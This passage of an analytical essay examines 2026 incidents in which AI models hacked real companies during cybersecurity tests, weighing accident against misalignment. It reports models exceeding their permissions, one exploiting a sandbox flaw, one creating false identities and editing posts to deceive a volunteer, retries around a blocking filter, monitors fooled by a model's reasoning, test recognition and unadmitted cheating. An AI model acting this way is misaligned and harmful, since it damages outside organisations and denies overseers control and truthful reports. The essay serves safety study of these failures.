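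The runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours, and nobody at Anthropic stopped any of them. The company began looking for such cases only on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a breach by its own models. Anthropic suspended its security tests that day and found three of the incidents the next day, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Two of the three affected organisations had not noticed, and Anthropic had not yet reached the third. The search covered about 141,000 test runs but missed the January case, which staff found in August while gathering records for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A wider search of 481 million records found no others as serious.

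Anthropic could have switched off any of these runs at any time, but it did not know it had a reason to. It was much like Wiener's overseer, who learns what the machine has done only after it has finished.

### Evidence that they were accidents

In July Anthropic judged the first three incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that runs a model and connects it to its tools. This view is reasonable because the models had received false information about their surroundings, and their instructions did not say which systems were off limits. Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the test machines had been isolated as intended.

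Its later experiments support part of the accident explanation. Researchers edited what the model had read in the incident records and reran it from that point many times. When they gave the internal research model a way to quit without penalty, it abandoned the task every time within four turns of losing its target. Opus 4.7 took some action against the real company in about 69 per cent of unaltered reruns, but in none of those where researchers added a note from the operator prohibiting access. A determined opponent would not have been so easy to stop, and the early version of Opus 4.6 had even been trying to give up.

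The Meta and Google cases also suggest a shared fault in the tests. In *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes a Meta spokesperson who blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular", which ran the test, for giving one of Meta's models internet access. In *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, Mann reports, from an unnamed source, that the model changed another company's internal systems. Willison (2026) also quotes a news report that Google had confirmed that Gemini hacked three companies in May, during another test run by Irregular.

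According to the report that Willison quotes, Irregular was also involved in the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, which links one contractor to cases at four developers. But little is known about how the Meta and Google models behaved once they were online. *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error* (Huo, 2026) described Meta's statement as brief and vague. A misconfiguration explains how a model reached the internet, but not why it attacked the systems it found there.

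### Evidence that they were more than accidents

By September Anthropic had changed its assessment and said its models had shown two kinds of misalignment: recklessness in pursuing a task, and biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue.

The evidence of bias is strongest for Mythos 5. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each result it had received during the incident, one at a time and without the surrounding context. The copies judged that 79 per cent of the results came from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly recognised signs of the real internet in only about 1 per cent of its actions. It could therefore recognise the evidence, but rarely did so while working on the task.

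Mythos 5 might have gone ahead even if it had recognised the evidence that the internet was real. In reruns, researchers added clues to this effect just as it was about to commit to its plan. The share of reruns in which it wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent, but it still went ahead in roughly 45 per cent of reruns, about as often as before. It gave up its original route only when the output included an explicit statement that the machine was on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to publish the package in 22 per cent of reruns.

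Instructions also quickly became less effective. A reminder to stay within the exercise stopped Mythos 5 in 90 per cent of reruns when it was the last thing the model had read, but in only 40 per cent when the model had taken three turns since. An overseer can hardly count on a clear instruction given at the start of a 30-hour task to still have much effect at the end.

Anthropic also tested whether its monitors would have caught the incidents. One monitor, which reviews records after the event, flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to conclude that everything was simulated. When researchers showed it only the actions and their results, it flagged about half. The weak Gemini judge failed in a similar way when the model it was judging learned to insert misleading comments, though Mythos 5 had probably not written its reasoning to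 fool a monitor.

Another filter, which blocks dangerous actions as they happen, would have denied 66 per cent of Mythos 5's actions. In a few reruns with this filter, the model often responded to a block by trying a similar action in a slightly different way. Its changes were simple, and Anthropic thinks the filter would have stopped it. But neither MCAS nor any other machine in the earlier cases looked for a way around a correction, as the model did.

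Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence in any of the four cases, and no sign of a goal beyond the assigned task. This is strong evidence against viewing the systems as opponents, because a system that intended to defeat its overseers would have had good reason to hide its actions. It is harder to establish whether Mythos 5 sincerely believed the internet was a simulation. It admitted possible harm in 27 per cent of its answers when researchers said the answer would be private, and in 13 per cent otherwise. Measurements of its internal workings weakly suggested unstated doubts, but Anthropic does not consider these measurements decisive.

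Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic's studies of its own products. Anthropic has signed an agreement for METR to investigate the incidents independently, with access to its staff and records. METR worked under tighter restrictions when Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They had to rely on Anthropic's own report, and the company could have vetoed publication, although it redacted nothing.

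### The British case and OpenAI's breach

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a security exercise 122 times with seven models, and deliberately gave them internet access so that they could download tools. In 10 of the runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

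In the worst run, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project. Although nobody had told it to deceive anyone, it created several false identities to press one of the project's volunteers to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the model edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity. It also left public messages offering to cooperate with other agents working on the same exercise, and later agents found and used what it had left behind.

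The volunteer refused the code. AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and shut down every run within about an hour. They found no lasting harm, but said that in several cases it was only narrowly avoided.

Some features of this case still fit an accident. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the exercise seem impossible to solve without going outside it. But Mythos 5 behaved the same way in other runs where it had what it needed to solve the exercise properly. AISI could not determine when, or how far, the model understood that it was dealing with real people. Even so, the model was acting strategically in the full sense when it changed its posts in response to what somebody had noticed.

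The model worked against the volunteer but, as far as anyone has found, not against AISI. It did not try to break out of its test environment or attack the institute's own systems, and staff had no reported difficulty shutting it down. It treated the volunteer's judgment as one more obstacle to reaching the flag. It might have treated its overseers the same way if they had been the obstacle, but there is no way to tell from this case.

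OpenAI's models got past a barrier that their overseers had put up. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) explains that they reached the internet by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in their test environment, whereas configuration errors had given Anthropic's and Meta's models access. OpenAI's models then entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, McKerchar, who works at the security company Sophos, calls this more a story about containment than about an attacker, and argues that familiar security measures still decide the outcome. That fairly describes the remedy, but this case differed from ordinary containment failures because the models themselves searched for the flaw.

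The security researcher Bruce Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls such conduct "genie behavior". In stories, a genie grants a wish in a way the wisher would never have accepted. The term suits these cases better than "accident" or "opponent" because the models pursued the goal people gave them but ignored the limits people took for granted. Such a model may still be as hard to contain as an opponent if those limits keep it from reaching its goal.

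### Consistent and random errors

*The Hot Mess of AI*, a study published before the incidents came to light, predicted that failures of advanced AI would look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. In it, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) had models attempt the same tasks many times and divided their errors into a consistent part and a random part:

error = bias² + variance

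incoherence = variance / error

Bias is the distance between a model's average result and the correct one. Variance measures how widely its results scatter around that average. Suppose three agents are each supposed to order 100 boxes, and each alternates between two amounts.

| Amounts ordered | Average | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 108 and 112 | 110 | 100 | 4 | 104 | 4% |
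| 98 and 114 | 106 | 36 | 64 | 100 | 64% |
| 90 and 110 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100% |

The total errors are almost the same, but the agent in the top row consistently orders too much, while the one in the bottom row is erratic but right on average. Averaging several attempts would correct only the erratic agent's errors.

Hägele and colleagues applied versions of this measure to science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI models and the Qwen3 family, usually with at least 30 attempts at each question. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the more its errors came from variance. Longer attempts at the same question were also more incoherent, although about as accurate, so the extra time that hard questions take does not fully explain the pattern.

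The effect of capability was less uniform. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors of both kinds. Their remaining errors became more consistent on easy questions but tended to become more random on the hardest ones, though the latter trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, small purpose-built models learned to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these models grew, bias fell much faster than variance, so they learned the objective sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently.

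If this pattern holds, long tasks should produce more erratic failures, and greater capability will not remove them. Deliberate opposition would then be somewhat less of a concern, because a system has to stay on course for a long time to carry out a plan against its overseers. Accidents would remain a concern, because averaging many attempts can reduce errors on exam questions but cannot undo an action such as deleting a customer's account.

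The 2026 incidents only partly fit the prediction. They did occur in very long runs, and Mythos 5 took nearly 1,900 actions in its worst one. But Opus 4.7 made the same unlikely mistake about the same company in four runs, which is hard to attribute to chance. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 and AISI cases, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 per cent of 150 runs. The simulation was designed to provoke bad behaviour, so the rate in ordinary use would be far lower. The internal research model stopped when it recognised a real company, but this seems to have been chance, because in reruns from that point it stopped within ten actions only 5.5 per cent of the time.

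Hägele and colleagues acknowledge a limitation that may explain the difference. Their tasks had clear correct answers, so they did not measure what happens when training rewards the wrong thing. They expect consistent errors to dominate in that case, because a more capable model will learn the wrong lesson more thoroughly. A model rewarded in training for finishing tasks, but seldom for giving up on impossible ones, would be consistently reluctant to stop.

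### Models that recognise a test

The engineers who flew the X-29 could rely on their tests because the aircraft did not behave differently when somebody was measuring it. But Anthropic warns that, as AI models become more capable, they may recognise when they are being evaluated and behave better then. They may also be able to get around the monitors meant to catch misbehaviour.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 per cent of the situations it takes to be real, but in 1 per cent of those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 80 per cent of tests, the measured rate is:

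0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10% = 2.8%

If a new version recognises 95 per cent of tests, the measured rate falls to about 1.5 per cent. The model then appears almost twice as safe as before, although its behaviour in real situations has not changed.

The summer's incidents involved the opposite mistake. Most of the models took real systems for part of a test and acted as if they could not hurt anyone. Anthropic suggests that training may encourage this, because so many training exercises are simulations. When Anthropic simulated the incidents, the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 also took severely harmful actions in about a third of runs, but only after correctly writing that their surroundings were fake. It is hard to know how much to blame them, because these actions are not wrong for a model that knows it is in a simulation, but a model that cannot tell simulations from real systems should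 not take them at all.

An overseer therefore cannot assume that a model will behave in real use as it did in a test. The model may behave well in a test because it suspects that someone is watching, or badly because it has concluded that nobody can get hurt. More realistic tests would help with both problems, but the most realistic tests give the model access to the real internet, which is how AISI's case arose.

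### Cheating and capability

The available figures do not show that the strongest models misbehave most, as we would expect if being outmatched were enough to weaken control. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* counts how often models broke the rules of the institute's security tests, for example by searching the internet for the solution or attacking a system outside the exercise. Every model tested tried to cheat at least some of the time, but the rate of cheating showed no clear trend with capability.

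An automated monitor counted the cheating attempts and may have missed some, so the true rates could be higher. The kinds of cheating varied widely between models, and a model often tried several methods in one evaluation. AISI concludes that cheating depends substantially on how developers train a model, not just on its capability.

Anthropic's experience with Mythos 5 supports the same conclusion. The company trained two versions, one with exercises that rewarded the model for accepting that a task was impossible. It released the version without these exercises because staff found it more usable and it scored only slightly worse on alignment tests. Anthropic now calls leaving them out a mistake. Mythos 5.1 is more capable than Mythos 5, but it did severe harm in 33 per cent of the simulated runs, compared with 82 per cent for Mythos 5.

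These results are encouraging for the argument from machines because they show that developers' choices can make a more capable model behave better. But if a model can recognise tests, part of the improvement might occur only during tests. Even a low rate of cheating can be risky, since a model that cheated on 1 per cent of its tasks would cheat 100 times in 10,000. AISI points out that more capable models may cheat in ways that do more damage and are harder to detect, even if they cheat no more often.

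When asked, the models in AISI's experiments did not reliably admit to cheating, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Often their written reasoning did not mention it either. In one test, which was impossible because of a configuration error, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own evaluation system, apparently only to get the answer. The attempt set off an alarm and failed because the system was secure.

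### A changing official judgement

The first edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, an assessment by a large group of experts chaired by Bengio, reported broad agreement in January 2025 that existing AI systems lacked the capabilities to undermine human control. The second edition, in February 2026, still held that they could not escape control altogether, but it said that they were improving in relevant abilities such as working autonomously and that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use. Researchers have also reported that some models resisted shutdown or interfered with oversight in tests.

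The break-ins came to light after the second edition, but they do not overturn its judgement. Every run ended, and nobody has reported that a model prevented its overseers from stopping it. In several cases, however, the overseers did not know there was anything to stop. Some experts ask whether a model could defeat a determined attempt to shut it down, but nobody made such an attempt during the many hours these models had on the real internet.
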